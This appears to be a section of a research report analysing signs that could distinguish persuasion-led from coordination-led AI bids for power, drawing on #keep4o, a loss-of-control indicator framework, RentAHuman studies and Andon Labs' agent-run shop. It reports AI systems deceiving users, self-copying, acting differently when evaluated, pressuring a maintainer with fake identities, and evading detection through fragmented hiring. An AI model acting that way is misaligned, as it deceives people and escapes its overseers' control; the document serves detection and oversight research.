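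Lopez compares the personas to parasites, and a commenter objected that this leaves out the users' reasons. In the commenter's view, people who post odd texts to help what they believe is a sentient being in trouble are acting out of misguided altruism, and calling this infection is like describing Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that the users were also acting on an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged. On either account, the users helped because of what they had come to believe, so this is persuasion even though it produced organised work.

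It is less clear that any AI intended the personas to spread. A persona whose users copy it will become more common than one whose users keep it to themselves, even if nothing intends that. Many users were hoping for an awakening and were proud to show it off. Lopez considers whether this was a deliberate takeover attempt but thinks the behaviour more likely emerged mostly without one. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, says that the talk of parasites has so far been mostly descriptive and asks what it would predict.

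The personas' shared language is weak evidence of a shared aim. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between language models, found similar talk of resonance, persistence and an inevitable "great convergence", but those themes came directly from the prompts that started the spread. Lopez's cases come from people who posted in public, so they don't show how many users met such a persona and ignored it.

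### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o", as Fortune (2026) recounts, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model again, and it did so on 13 February despite larger protests.

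In August 2025, many people publicly demanded, for various reasons, that OpenAI keep GPT-4o running. Anyone looking for a persuasion-led bid for power would notice such demands. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days that month. About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13 percent expressed dependence on it for work. Some users had named their companion and thought it could not survive on another model. Others had built their working habits around GPT-4o and were angry that it disappeared without notice.

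Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29 percent users' rights and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count under two headings. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, for most of the sorting. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten each, and Lai's came from only 381, so both studies describe a vocal group and may not represent GPT-4o's users in general.

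Most #keep4o campaigners look more like sympathisers or dissatisfied customers than believers. Asking whether they would stop without pay makes little sense, because many of them were paying OpenAI. There was also no known secret for them to discover. OpenAI had openly withdrawn an April 2025 update because it made GPT-4o too flattering, and the #keep4o community answered the charge of sycophancy by saying that its members used the model as a "cognitive prosthetic".

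Neither study shows that GPT-4o asked anyone to defend it. Wu found that posting rose sharply around OpenAI's own decisions, as it would if customers were angry at the company. But a model urging its users to protest might produce the same peaks, because users would be talking to it about its removal on those days. Private conversations could help settle this, but both studies used public posts. Lopez wondered whether the August success was really luck, but gave no direct evidence that the model had planned it.

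A model could gain defenders without trying to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A company might cause this by accident when it trains a chatbot to be pleasant.

The support did not protect GPT-4o for long. OpenAI (2026) said that by January only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day. Some users tried to keep it running by connecting their own software to OpenAI's developer service, where versions of the model remained available. But OpenAI controlled the servers those versions ran on, and four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it removed the version that had tracked the ChatGPT model.

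## What makes a sign tell one route from the other

A sign is something an outside observer could record that is more likely under one explanation than another. An observation's likelihood ratio is its probability under one explanation divided by its probability under the other, so an observation with a ratio of 1 favors neither. The surge of #keep4o posts is weak evidence of its cause, because either angry customers or a model urging its users to protest could explain it.

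### Bayes' rule and base rates

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a sign should change an observer's mind. In its simplest form it works with odds:

revised odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how CIA analysts tested this rule. In one example, a foreign power moves troops to a border, and an analyst judges the move twice as likely if war is imminent as if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. If the analyst had put the odds of war at 1 to 10, they become 2 to 10, and the probability of war rises from about 9 percent to about 17 percent.

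The starting odds should reflect the base rate, which is how common something is before you consider any particular evidence. People tend to neglect the base rate, and Heuer (1999) gives an example from the Vietnam War in the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. A pilot reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked at twilight. In tests, the pilot identifies such planes correctly 80 percent of the time, but 85 percent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and only 15 percent are Cambodian. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian planes and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian ones. Only 12 of the 29 reports of a Cambodian plane, or 41 percent, would be right.

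### Evidence that fits every explanation

Heuer calls evidence diagnostic when it affects which of several explanations looks more likely. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he compares weak evidence to a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well has no diagnostic value, however much of it there is.

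He thought analysts often missed this because they picked a favourite explanation and collected whatever agreed with it. His remedy was a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst compares each piece of evidence with every explanation before moving to the next. In a made-up example about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, Saddam Hussein's public statements have no diagnostic value, because he might threaten to retaliate and not do it, or promise not to and then do it. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad do have some diagnostic value. An AI's own account of its aims has the same weakness as Saddam's statements.

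In at least one experiment, people who used Heuer's full procedure judged probabilities no more coherently than people who used no technique. But his point about diagnosticity follows from Bayes' rule, so it doesn't depend on the procedure.

Lying to users doesn't tell one route from the other, because an AI on either route might do it, and so might one that is only trying to finish a task. Lying is also common. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), a monitoring project called the Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 reports of AI systems lying, ignoring instructions or escaping their users' control in July 2026, almost double the June figure. Some of that increase may come from wider use of AI or from people reporting more.

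A sign can fit every explanation and still be far more probable under one of them. Heuer allows for this by suggesting that analysts can put probabilities in the table instead of pluses and minuses.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI agent's account suddenly posts a large number of job adverts. All the figures here are invented. Such a burst has a probability of 0.6 if the agent is making a coordination-led bid for power, 0.1 if it is making a persuasion-led bid and 0.01 if it is in ordinary use. Each kind of bid has a base rate of 5 in a million. Among ten million accounts, the numbers would be:

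| Explanation | Accounts | Probability of a burst | Accounts with a burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination-led bid | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Persuasion-led bid | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Ordinary use | 9,999,900 | 0.01 | 99,999 |

The odds between the two routes started even and are now 30 to 5, or 6 to 1 in favour of coordination. But only 30 of the 100,034 accounts that posted a burst are making a coordination-led bid. Seeing a burst raises the probability of such a bid 60-fold, to only about 0.03 percent.

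Telling the routes apart is therefore a different problem from detecting a bid. To tell them apart, an investigator compares 0.6 with 0.1. Detecting a bid requires comparing both figures with 0.01 and then allowing for the base rate. An investigator who used only the 6 to 1 ratio might wrongly accuse many recruitment agencies.

Other signs raise the probability of a bid without showing which route it takes. Suppose an agent copies itself, without permission, to a server that its developer doesn't control, and that the probability of this is 0.3 under either kind of bid and 1 in 100,000 in ordinary use. Among the ten million accounts, 15 agents on each route would do it, along with about 100 in ordinary use. Seeing an agent do this therefore raises the probability of a bid to 23 percent but leaves the two routes equally likely.

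The two signs work well together. Of the accounts that posted a burst, about 9 coordination-led bids, 1.5 persuasion-led bids and 1 ordinary account would also show the copying. An account that shows both signs therefore has a 91 percent probability of being some kind of bid, and if it is one, the odds are still 6 to 1 that it is coordination-led.

That calculation assumes that the signs are independent, so that among ordinary accounts a burst of adverts makes copying no more likely. Zlotnick warns that evidence is often not independent. In his example, a large country threatens a small neighbour for months and then moves troops to the border. The threats have already ruled out a peaceful explanation, and the only remaining alternative to invasion is heavy pressure that stops just short of it. Such pressure would also involve moving troops, so the troop movements hardly change the odds of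 invasion.

"Ordinary use" is a similarly broad category. Some accounts that post many adverts might belong to laboratories that hire testers and also run experiments in which agents copy themselves. If 1 in 1,000 of the ordinary accounts with a burst of adverts also showed agents copying themselves, there would be about 100 such accounts instead of 1, and the probability of a coordination-led bid would fall from 78 percent to 8 percent.

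Real figures would be hard to get. A jobs site could measure how often ordinary accounts post bursts, but nobody has observed enough bids for power to measure the other two probabilities or the base rates. The result also depends on the starting odds between the routes. If coordination-led bids were three times as common as persuasion-led ones, the same burst would make the odds 18 to 1 in favor of coordination.

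### The Institute for Security and Technology's framework

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation found no clear consensus on the best warning signs that people were losing control of an AI system. They also found that detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

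In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a common framework in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The framework is borrowed from military intelligence, where Cold War analysts watched for preparations such as troop deployments. An indicator is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. For example, an AI resisting shutdown is an indicator, and a record of a model disabling its shutdown script is an indication.

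The framework has seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned
- manipulation, which includes finding and exploiting vulnerable users
- deception, or systematically creating false beliefs
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as getting access, permissions or help beyond what the system is allowed
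- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training
- model and behaviour drift, or a gradual loss of alignment after release

The authors then grade the overall situation on six levels, counting the baseline:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
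| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised and corrective measures failing, with harm on a large scale |

### Whether the framework separates the routes

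The report's indicators nearly separate coordination from persuasion. Its summary lists "recruiting human assistance" as a form of resource acquisition, alongside getting restricted access and permissions, and lists manipulation as a separate indicator. An observer who counted the two separately might get a rough idea of which route an AI was taking.

However, the fuller definition narrows the first category to recruiting people "through manipulation". This excludes an AI that honestly advertises a job and pays the agreed wage, which is the clearest case of coordination. The paper's expected signs of resource acquisition are unusual software requests, network connections, permission requests and attempts to take data. None of these would reveal an agent paying a freelancer from an account it was allowed to use.

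The manipulation indicator also has gaps. It focuses on vulnerable targets and weak oversight, so it might not cover a public campaign that won people over with sound arguments, even if the AI's bid for power depended on that campaign.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' own examples suggest that the categories are hard to apply. They link GPT-4's hiring of a TaskRabbit worker to deception, self-preservation and scheming, but not to resource acquisition. They assign none of their eleven groups of observed cases to resource acquisition, although they write that all seven indicators have appeared in practice.

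The levels can't separate the routes, because they measure how widespread and serious the behaviour is. An AI that manipulates and deceives users in several products would be at Level 3, and so would one that schemes and acquires resources in several companies. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. That is a sensible question for a government deciding how urgently to act, but the answer could be the same for either route.

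The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applies the levels to several incidents from that summer. In the one the institute found most worrying, an agent in a British government test invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. The institute found resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in this case, but rated the incidents as a whole at Level 2. Two indicators together can be enough for Level 3, so the rating leaves some doubt about how to apply the criteria.

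The manipulation label could also mislead someone trying to identify the route. The agent needed one person to approve one piece of code. It wasn't trying to change anyone's loyalties and didn't organise a workforce, so by the definitions here its plan was neither persuasion-led nor coordination-led. The institute thought the agents in all these incidents were focused on their assigned tasks and had no broader goal.

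An observer could still use the framework by recording each indicator separately and adding the kinds of evidence it lacks, especially evidence of honest hiring and open campaigning. The level would then show how serious the situation was, and the separate records might help the observer tell which route the AI was taking.

### The problem of attribution

Attribution means establishing who or what is behind an observed activity, including whether an AI acted for itself or for a human. For a burst of job adverts, an investigator would first have to find out whether a person or an AI agent wrote them. If an agent wrote them, the investigator would then have to identify the model and whoever runs it, and finally find out why the agent posted them. Its user may have asked for them, it may have misunderstood an instruction, or it may have been pursuing an aim of its own.

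Identifying the model can be much easier than explaining what it did. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous agent. On 21 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI publicly attributed the intrusion to two OpenAI models. The institute still wanted to see the instructions people had given the agents in that summer's incidents, because without them it was hard to separate the models' own behaviour from the effects of poorly specified limits.

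People can disagree about the explanation even when they know which model was involved. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that AI safety researchers have largely treated the summer's incidents as an alignment crisis. Kapoor and Narayanan present their own reading as a middle ground between those researchers and cybersecurity specialists.

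Human misuse is especially hard to distinguish from coordination-led power seeking, because a criminal who tells an agent to hire people would leave much the same trail as a misaligned AI hiring them for itself. Suppose that criminals were behind 120 of the 99,999 ordinary bursts in the invented example. Even if an investigator could exclude every lawful account, 120 criminal operations would remain alongside the 30 coordination-led bids and the 5 persuasion-led ones, so the probability that any one of these accounts was making a coordination-led bid would be about 19 percent. The investigator could be almost sure that an account was organising workers for a bad purpose without knowing whether a human or an AI was behind it.

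The human's instructions would be better evidence, as would activity that continued after the human told the agent to stop. But either would most likely be in a developer's logs, which a jobs site or a bank wouldn't normally have access to. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI systems can do.

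### When the AI knows about the sign

A sign becomes less useful once an AI knows people are looking for it. If the AI learns that a burst of adverts will lead to a review, it can spread the adverts over several weeks or across fifty accounts. Suppose this cuts the probability of a burst under a coordination-led bid from 0.6 to 0.05, while the other figures stay the same. A burst would then favour persuasion by 2 to 1, and anyone still using the old ratio would draw the wrong conclusion.

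The absence of a burst also becomes less reassuring once the AI adapts. Before it adapts, an account with no burst is about 0.4 times as likely under a coordination-led bid as under ordinary use. Afterwards the ratio is 0.96, so the absence of a burst provides almost no evidence.

Heuer describes a similar mistake before India's 1998 nuclear tests, when American intelligence reported no indication that India would test soon. He thought analysts should have considered that India might be planning a test and hiding the preparations, and asked whether they could realistically expect to see evidence of it. He also suggested rating each piece of evidence by how easily someone could conceal or fake it. For example, an AI planning a propaganda campaign could post a few hundred job adverts just to mislead investigators.

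There is some evidence that AI models change their behaviour when they think people are watching. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which found that models acted covertly less often when they recognised they were being evaluated. Recognising a test is easier than avoiding detection for months outside one, but a capable AI might do both. Published lists of warning signs could help it, since developers train models on large amounts of public text.

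Keeping the list secret would slow this down, but outsiders then couldn't check whether the signs work. Evidence can also go out of date without any deception. Zlotnick points out that a government's assurance about its policy loses value over time because governments make new decisions. Similarly, a developer may update a model within months, and a plan that begins with hiring may turn to persuasion later.

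### Criteria for a good sign

A good sign would be hard to avoid, visible early, rare in ordinary use and specific to one route. Few signs are likely to meet all four criteria.

A sign is hard to avoid if the AI can't suppress it without damaging its own plan. The AI can easily reword an advert or open another account, but it can't direct thirty workers without getting instructions to them, and a plan that depends on public support can't stay hidden from the public. Signs that are hard to avoid should remain useful after the AI learns about them.

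A sign also has to appear while people can still act on it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use on a large scale, and that AI systems can act faster than people can respond. A burst of adverts does well here because it comes before the hired people have done any work.

If bids for power are rare, a single sign must be extremely rare among ordinary accounts to make a bid as likely as not. In the invented example, 1 account in 100,000 is making a bid of either kind, so the sign needs a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. If it appeared in half of all bids, it could appear in only 5 of every million ordinary accounts. Three independent signs with ratios of 50 each would do slightly better, with a combined ratio of 125,000. A much weaker sign can still be useful if the next check takes little work. The burst of adverts narrows ten million accounts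 to about 100,000 and keeps 30 of the 50 coordination-led bids.

A sign tells one route from the other only if it is much more likely under one than under the other. Unauthorised copying is alarming, but it fails this test because it is about as likely under both. Heuer's advice to decide in advance what would change one's mind is useful here, because almost any behaviour can look like part of a plan once an investigator has decided what the plan is. The investigator can write down a list of what would change their mind without publishing it.

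Two of the criteria, that a sign be hard for the AI to avoid and that it be rare in ordinary activity, tend to conflict. An AI organising people has to find workers, instruct them and pay them, but so does any ordinary employer, so these signs are extremely common. A careful AI could often avoid the rarer signs, such as false identities or strange secrecy about a job. A single sign is therefore unlikely to be enough. Unusual combinations of ordinary activity are more promising, provided that somebody can see enough of the activity to notice them.

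## AI agents hiring people

Since February 2026, RentAHuman, the website Krook describes, has let AI agents find, instruct and pay workers. Other agents have used ordinary job sites to hire staff for a shop and a café. Nobody has shown that any of this hiring was part of a bid for power, so it is useful mainly as a record of ordinary hiring by agents.

### How an agent hires through RentAHuman

An AI agent that needs a photograph of a shopfront in another city can use the site RentAHuman to hire someone to take it. The agent can connect through an API, a set of commands that lets one program use another directly, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. People who want to hire someone use the site's web pages.

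RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* describes the steps. The agent posts the task with a location, a budget and the required proof, in this case the photo. People nearby apply. The client checks whether their profiles are verified and picks one, or lets the agent choose. The worker takes the photo and submits it. Meanwhile, a third party holds the payment in escrow until the client approves the work. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, workers receive cryptocurrency, credits on the site or a payment through Stripe. Humans set up the agent and step in only when it gets stuck.

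Other services involve the user more directly in the decision. GetterDone, a rival, requires the user to confirm every paid action in the conversation with the agent and enforces spending limits on its own servers.

In early December 2026, RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles, which together listed over 100 countries. Most of these people seem to have joined at the start, since the founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims in *RentAHuman*, a page on the startup investor Y Combinator's website, that the service had 500,000 users in its first two weeks.

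Not every profile belongs to someone looking for work. The commentator in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) signed up mostly out of curiosity. Work was also hard to get early on. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), for example, earned nothing.

### Mehta and Deshkumar's study

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded the 303 jobs publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site launched. The prefix of each client's identifier showed how the client had connected. Clients posted 204 of the jobs through the web pages, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The researchers call the API and MCP postings programmatic, and these made up 99 of the 303, or 32.7 percent.

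The site also labelled each client by type. It labelled 300 of the 303 postings as coming from a human, including all 99 programmatic ones. It labelled two of the rest "other" and one "founder". Readers of the adverts therefore could not reliably tell whether a client was a person or a program.

The median pay was $25 per worker, once the researchers had left out two joke postings that offered about a million dollars each. More than a third of the jobs paid less than $10. Applicants were plentiful, with a median of 29 per posting, but very few got the work. The 303 postings offered 12,049 places, because a single posting could ask for hundreds of people. Mehta and Deshkumar count 295 filled places, which is 2.4 percent, although their breakdown by channel puts the share at 0.8 percent. (Their totals for applications disagree too, at 50,953 in one place and 29,953 in another.)

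One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The client never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 jobs that clients had marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled, and the researchers suspect that clients often got work this way without paying. One application can't show how often this happened, and some clients may have closed adverts they no longer needed.

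The researchers then looked for three signatures of automation:

- **Bursts.** About 42 percent of consecutive programmatic postings came less than a minute apart, compared with 17 percent of those from the web pages. The busiest MCP account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds.
- **Reused templates.** A program that compared titles found 55 groups of near-identical ones. Some came from a single account that kept posting variants of the same job.
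- **Callback addresses.** These are web addresses where a program collects results. One system hired people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to such an address.

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the postings they considered abusive into six classes: 12 cases of reconnaissance and verification, 8 of fraud with accounts and credentials, 5 of social media manipulation, 5 of referral fraud, 4 of impersonating someone at work and 1 request for help with login codes. They also wrote seven simple screening rules and tried them on all 303 postings.

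| What the rule looks for | Postings flagged |
|---|---|
| Requests to create accounts | 8 |
| Shared passwords or other credentials | 4 |
| Payment or contact outside the site | 18 |
| Help with login codes | 1 |
| Secrecy or impersonation | 2 |
| Many places at low pay | 35 |
| Paid social media follows | 5 |
| Any of the seven | 52 |

They count 51 of the 52 flagged postings as real abuse and only one as a false alarm.

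### What the study can support

Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a programmatic posting does not necessarily come from an autonomous agent. A person might have written a script that posts twenty jobs, or told an assistant exactly what to post, and the identifier would look the same as if an agent had decided to hire someone. An agent that operates a web browser, however, looks like a human client. The 32.7 percent therefore measures how clients connected to the site, and the share of jobs that agents chose to post could be higher or lower.

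None of the three signatures can rule out that a human made the decisions. Twenty jobs at 28-second intervals almost certainly came from software, but a human may have decided on all twenty. Firms reuse the wording of their job adverts all the time. The comparison of gaps also pools every client on a channel, so two strangers who posted in the same minute would count as a burst. Such coincidences were quite likely in launch week, when clients posted 57 percent of the jobs.

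One of the callback addresses was the one a computer uses for itself, so a worker who tried to submit results there would have reached their own machine. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that a program wrote the advert. It gives little reason to think this advert belonged to a working system, though the same client also used addresses that outsiders could have reached.

The screening rules performed so well partly because Mehta and Deshkumar tested them on the postings they were built from. The researchers argue that this wasn't circular because they labelled the postings before writing the rules. That order stops the rules from influencing the labels, but it lets the researchers fit the rules to postings they have already read. The labels weren't fully independent of the rules either, because the researchers re-examined two borderline postings that the rules had caught and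 then counted them as abuse. They also left obvious tests and spam out of the count of false alarms. A fair test would apply the same rules to postings from a later month.

The counts are also inconsistent. The six classes contain 35 postings, or slightly fewer if the two that the researchers put in two classes are counted once each, yet the rules reportedly found 51 abusive postings. If the 35 were the only abusive postings, at least 17 of the 52 flags were false alarms. The count for the rule that flags many places at low pay is the most doubtful. That rule reportedly found 34 abusive postings, but five of the 35 classified postings were for only one worker each, so it could have found at most 30.

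The definition of abuse was also broad. Both coders marked a job posted by an agent called Clawdia, apparently the Pepsi job in Barcelona, as relevant to security. The researchers also cite it as suggestive evidence of an agent with misaligned goals, meaning one that uses the site in ways its user did not foresee or approve. Their other example is an account called "Cursor Agent", which posted seven programming and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. They could not rule out a human behind either account, and they had no record of what the users had asked for.

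Later evidence suggests that humans posted most of the site's jobs. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 779 eligible job listings at the end of May, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labeled "human", 72 "agent" or "bot", and 31 something else. The 72 listings came from only 20 display names, and nobody had verified the labels. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that humans who run or use agents post most of the jobs.

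The same article reports that in October someone earned $70 by standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." The client was in fact a person, Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try out the site.

### A shop and a café with agents in charge

Andon Labs, a startup, tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, which involves much more than posting odd jobs. For Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with real customers and staff, the lab signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website, Luna lists a bank account, email, a phone system and hiring among the things it controls.

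*The AI store manager fired its first human* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the AI, Luna, advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. Luna hired two full-time workers. blooloop quotes Andon Labs as saying that Luna "in the end made a hiring decision", but the lab is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

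*Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Andon Labs has also signed a lease on a café in Stockholm and given an agent named Mona a budget and authority over the café's operations. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened résumés, held phone interviews and made offers, all of which Fortune (2026) describes as autonomous.

The dismissal of one of Luna's workers in August shows why it is worth asking who approved each decision. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* presents the decision as Luna's. According to The Next Web, Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while the worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna gave warnings and arranged training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the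 worker was still suitable. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

| Decision | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Leasing the shop | Nothing | Andon Labs signed the lease |
| Buying for the shop | Luna chose the stock | Andon Labs staff approved significant purchases |
| Hiring shop staff | Luna advertised, interviewed and chose | Andon Labs became the legal employer |
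| Dismissing a worker | Luna recommended it after a prompt | Andon Labs staff prompted, reviewed and carried it out |
| Hiring a barista in Stockholm | The lead agent did everything up to the offer | Nothing, by Fortune's account |

Most of what outsiders know about these businesses comes from Andon Labs, which benefits when its agents look independent. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease, but Moneywise reports that the lab's staff still approve significant purchases. The agents probably had the most independence in hiring, since they apparently ran it from the first advert to the offer.

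The agents hired people even though they did other parts of the job badly. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint a shopfront in San Francisco. Recruiting for a shop may be easier than running one. If so, an AI could assemble a workforce some time before it could use one well.

Luna also behaved in ways that would look alarming in an anonymous employer. The Next Web reports that it sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked, to avoid putting off good candidates. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records that Luna made false statements about its own actions and surveilled staff. These are good reasons to worry about AI managers but weak signs of a bid for power, because Luna was doing a job its owners had given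 it, and they knew it was hiring people.

### Ordinary hiring and signs of a bid

Most of the features that look suspicious in a single job are common. Among the listings YeckehZaare examined, 37 percent required a photo as proof, 31 percent required workers to prove their identity and 19 percent involved repeated checks. Strange jobs with no stated purpose are also a normal part of business on the site. Pérez Colomé found one that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto City Hall for ten minutes and recording a video, and somebody did it. The client might have been collecting data or making art, but an observer could not tell from the advert.

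A hidden employer behind many jobs would be more informative. Suppose four accounts with different names advertise in the same town. One wants someone to rent a storage unit, and the others want an electrician, someone to receive a delivery of servers and someone to connect them. Each job is ordinary, and the workers don't need to know about one another or the purpose. If all four accounts send their results to the same callback address, somebody is probably assembling a small data centre and trying to hide it.

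An AI making a coordination-led bid would have a strong reason to hide like this. An honest client usually gains from keeping one account, because good reviews attract better workers. But recruitment agencies also hide their clients' names, and fraudsters routinely use several accounts. With the invented base rate of 5 in a million used earlier, the probability of a bid would rise to only about 1 in 10,000 if a hidden employer were 20 times as likely under a coordination-led bid as in ordinary use. That would justify a closer look at the accounts but not an accusation.

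The next question is whom the employer is hiding from. Concealment from workers is common and often innocent, but it is much stranger for an agent to hide its hiring from its own user or from the company that legally employs the staff. Andon Market would start to resemble a bid for power if Luna used the shop's money to rent servers and paid someone to maintain them without telling Andon Labs. Even then, the explanation could be innocent. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that a coding assistant could hire people for parts of a job without the developer noticing.

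Hiring people is also a stronger sign of power seeking when the jobs together give the agent resources it can keep using, such as a lease, a company registration, a bank account or a rack of servers, rather than a photograph or a delivered drink. This is especially true if the assigned task didn't require those resources. Growing businesses acquire them too, but normally an identifiable person asked for them and is responsible for the debts.

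The kind of work advertised can also help tell the two routes apart. Five postings in the February study paid people to follow or promote social media accounts, and one such campaign offered 500 places at $1 each. An AI that needed to change public opinion might buy followers and promotion to make its message look popular. Although it would be hiring people, its plan would still depend on persuading the audience. Adverts for premises, equipment and people to manage other workers point more towards coordination.

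A hiring site can check some of this. The busiest MCP account in February used three display names, "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", which could have confused workers, but the site had one identifier for all three. The site can also compare callback addresses and wording across accounts, and payment records might connect accounts that draw on the same money. The seven screening rules would not be enough, because they are meant to detect fraud. An advert for someone to install servers at an honest wage would probably pass all of them.

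No single site can monitor all hiring by AI agents, however. At the end of May, RentAHuman had nearly all the listings on the specialist sites that YeckehZaare searched, so one company could observe most of that small market. But Luna hired its staff through Indeed. If an AI spread four jobs across four ordinary sites, each site would have only one normal advert.

Sites could require a person to confirm each paid job, as GetterDone does. This would expose an agent that was hiring without its user's knowledge, provided the agent couldn't confirm jobs itself. It would not stop an AI whose human ally owned the account and approved every job.

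## Tasks split so that no worker sees the purpose

Suppose four accounts hire people in one town to rent a storage unit, wire it, receive some servers and connect them. If one hidden employer controls all four accounts, this is task fragmentation, which means dividing a project so that each worker sees only one harmless-looking part.

Ordinary employers divide work too. Someone who makes door handles for a car company may never see a finished car, but they know the company makes cars, and a manager would tell them which model the handles were for. In a fragmented project, a worker who asks what the work is for gets a refusal or a false answer, and the other workers can't help because they don't know either.

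Some lawful projects also hide their purpose from workers. Most Manhattan Project workers didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. But they knew they were doing war work for the American government, and officials who answered to the president knew the purpose. Splitting tasks this way is worrying when no accountable person knows the purpose, not even the user the AI is supposed to be acting for.

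Splitting up tasks suits a coordination-led bid because the recruits only need to care about their pay. The AI loses little by hiding its purpose from them, and they can reveal less. A persuasion-led bid can't rely on splitting tasks in the same way, since people can't defend a cause they have never heard of. An AI that wanted the public to oppose its shutdown could hire one stranger to print leaflets and another to deliver them, but anyone who read a leaflet would learn what the campaign was for.

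Splitting tasks in this way is therefore evidence for coordination over persuasion. It is much weaker evidence of whether an AI or a human is in charge, because smugglers, fraudsters and intelligence services also hide the purpose of tasks from their helpers.

### Krook's analysis of responsibility

Krook compares an AI agent that hires people for a crime to the mastermind in a heist film, who may be the only character who knows the whole plan. English law can already hold a human mastermind responsible for what an unwitting helper does. In an old case Krook cites, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, who was an innocent agent because she didn't know about the poison.

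A worker who suspects a crime and chooses not to ask may lose this protection, because wilful ignorance can count as a guilty state of mind. But wilful ignorance may be hard to prove. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see only a description of the task, so they can plausibly deny knowing its purpose.

If an AI planned the crime, responsibility moves up to something that no court can convict. Krook introduces the problem with three scenarios:

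- A user gives a lawful instruction to make money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people on Fiverr to found the company and organise its meetings.
- Nobody can identify the user or recover the instructions, so it is unclear whether the agent did what the user wanted.
- A user directs several agents, which direct further agents and hire people. The branches know little about one another, like the cells of a terrorist organisation.

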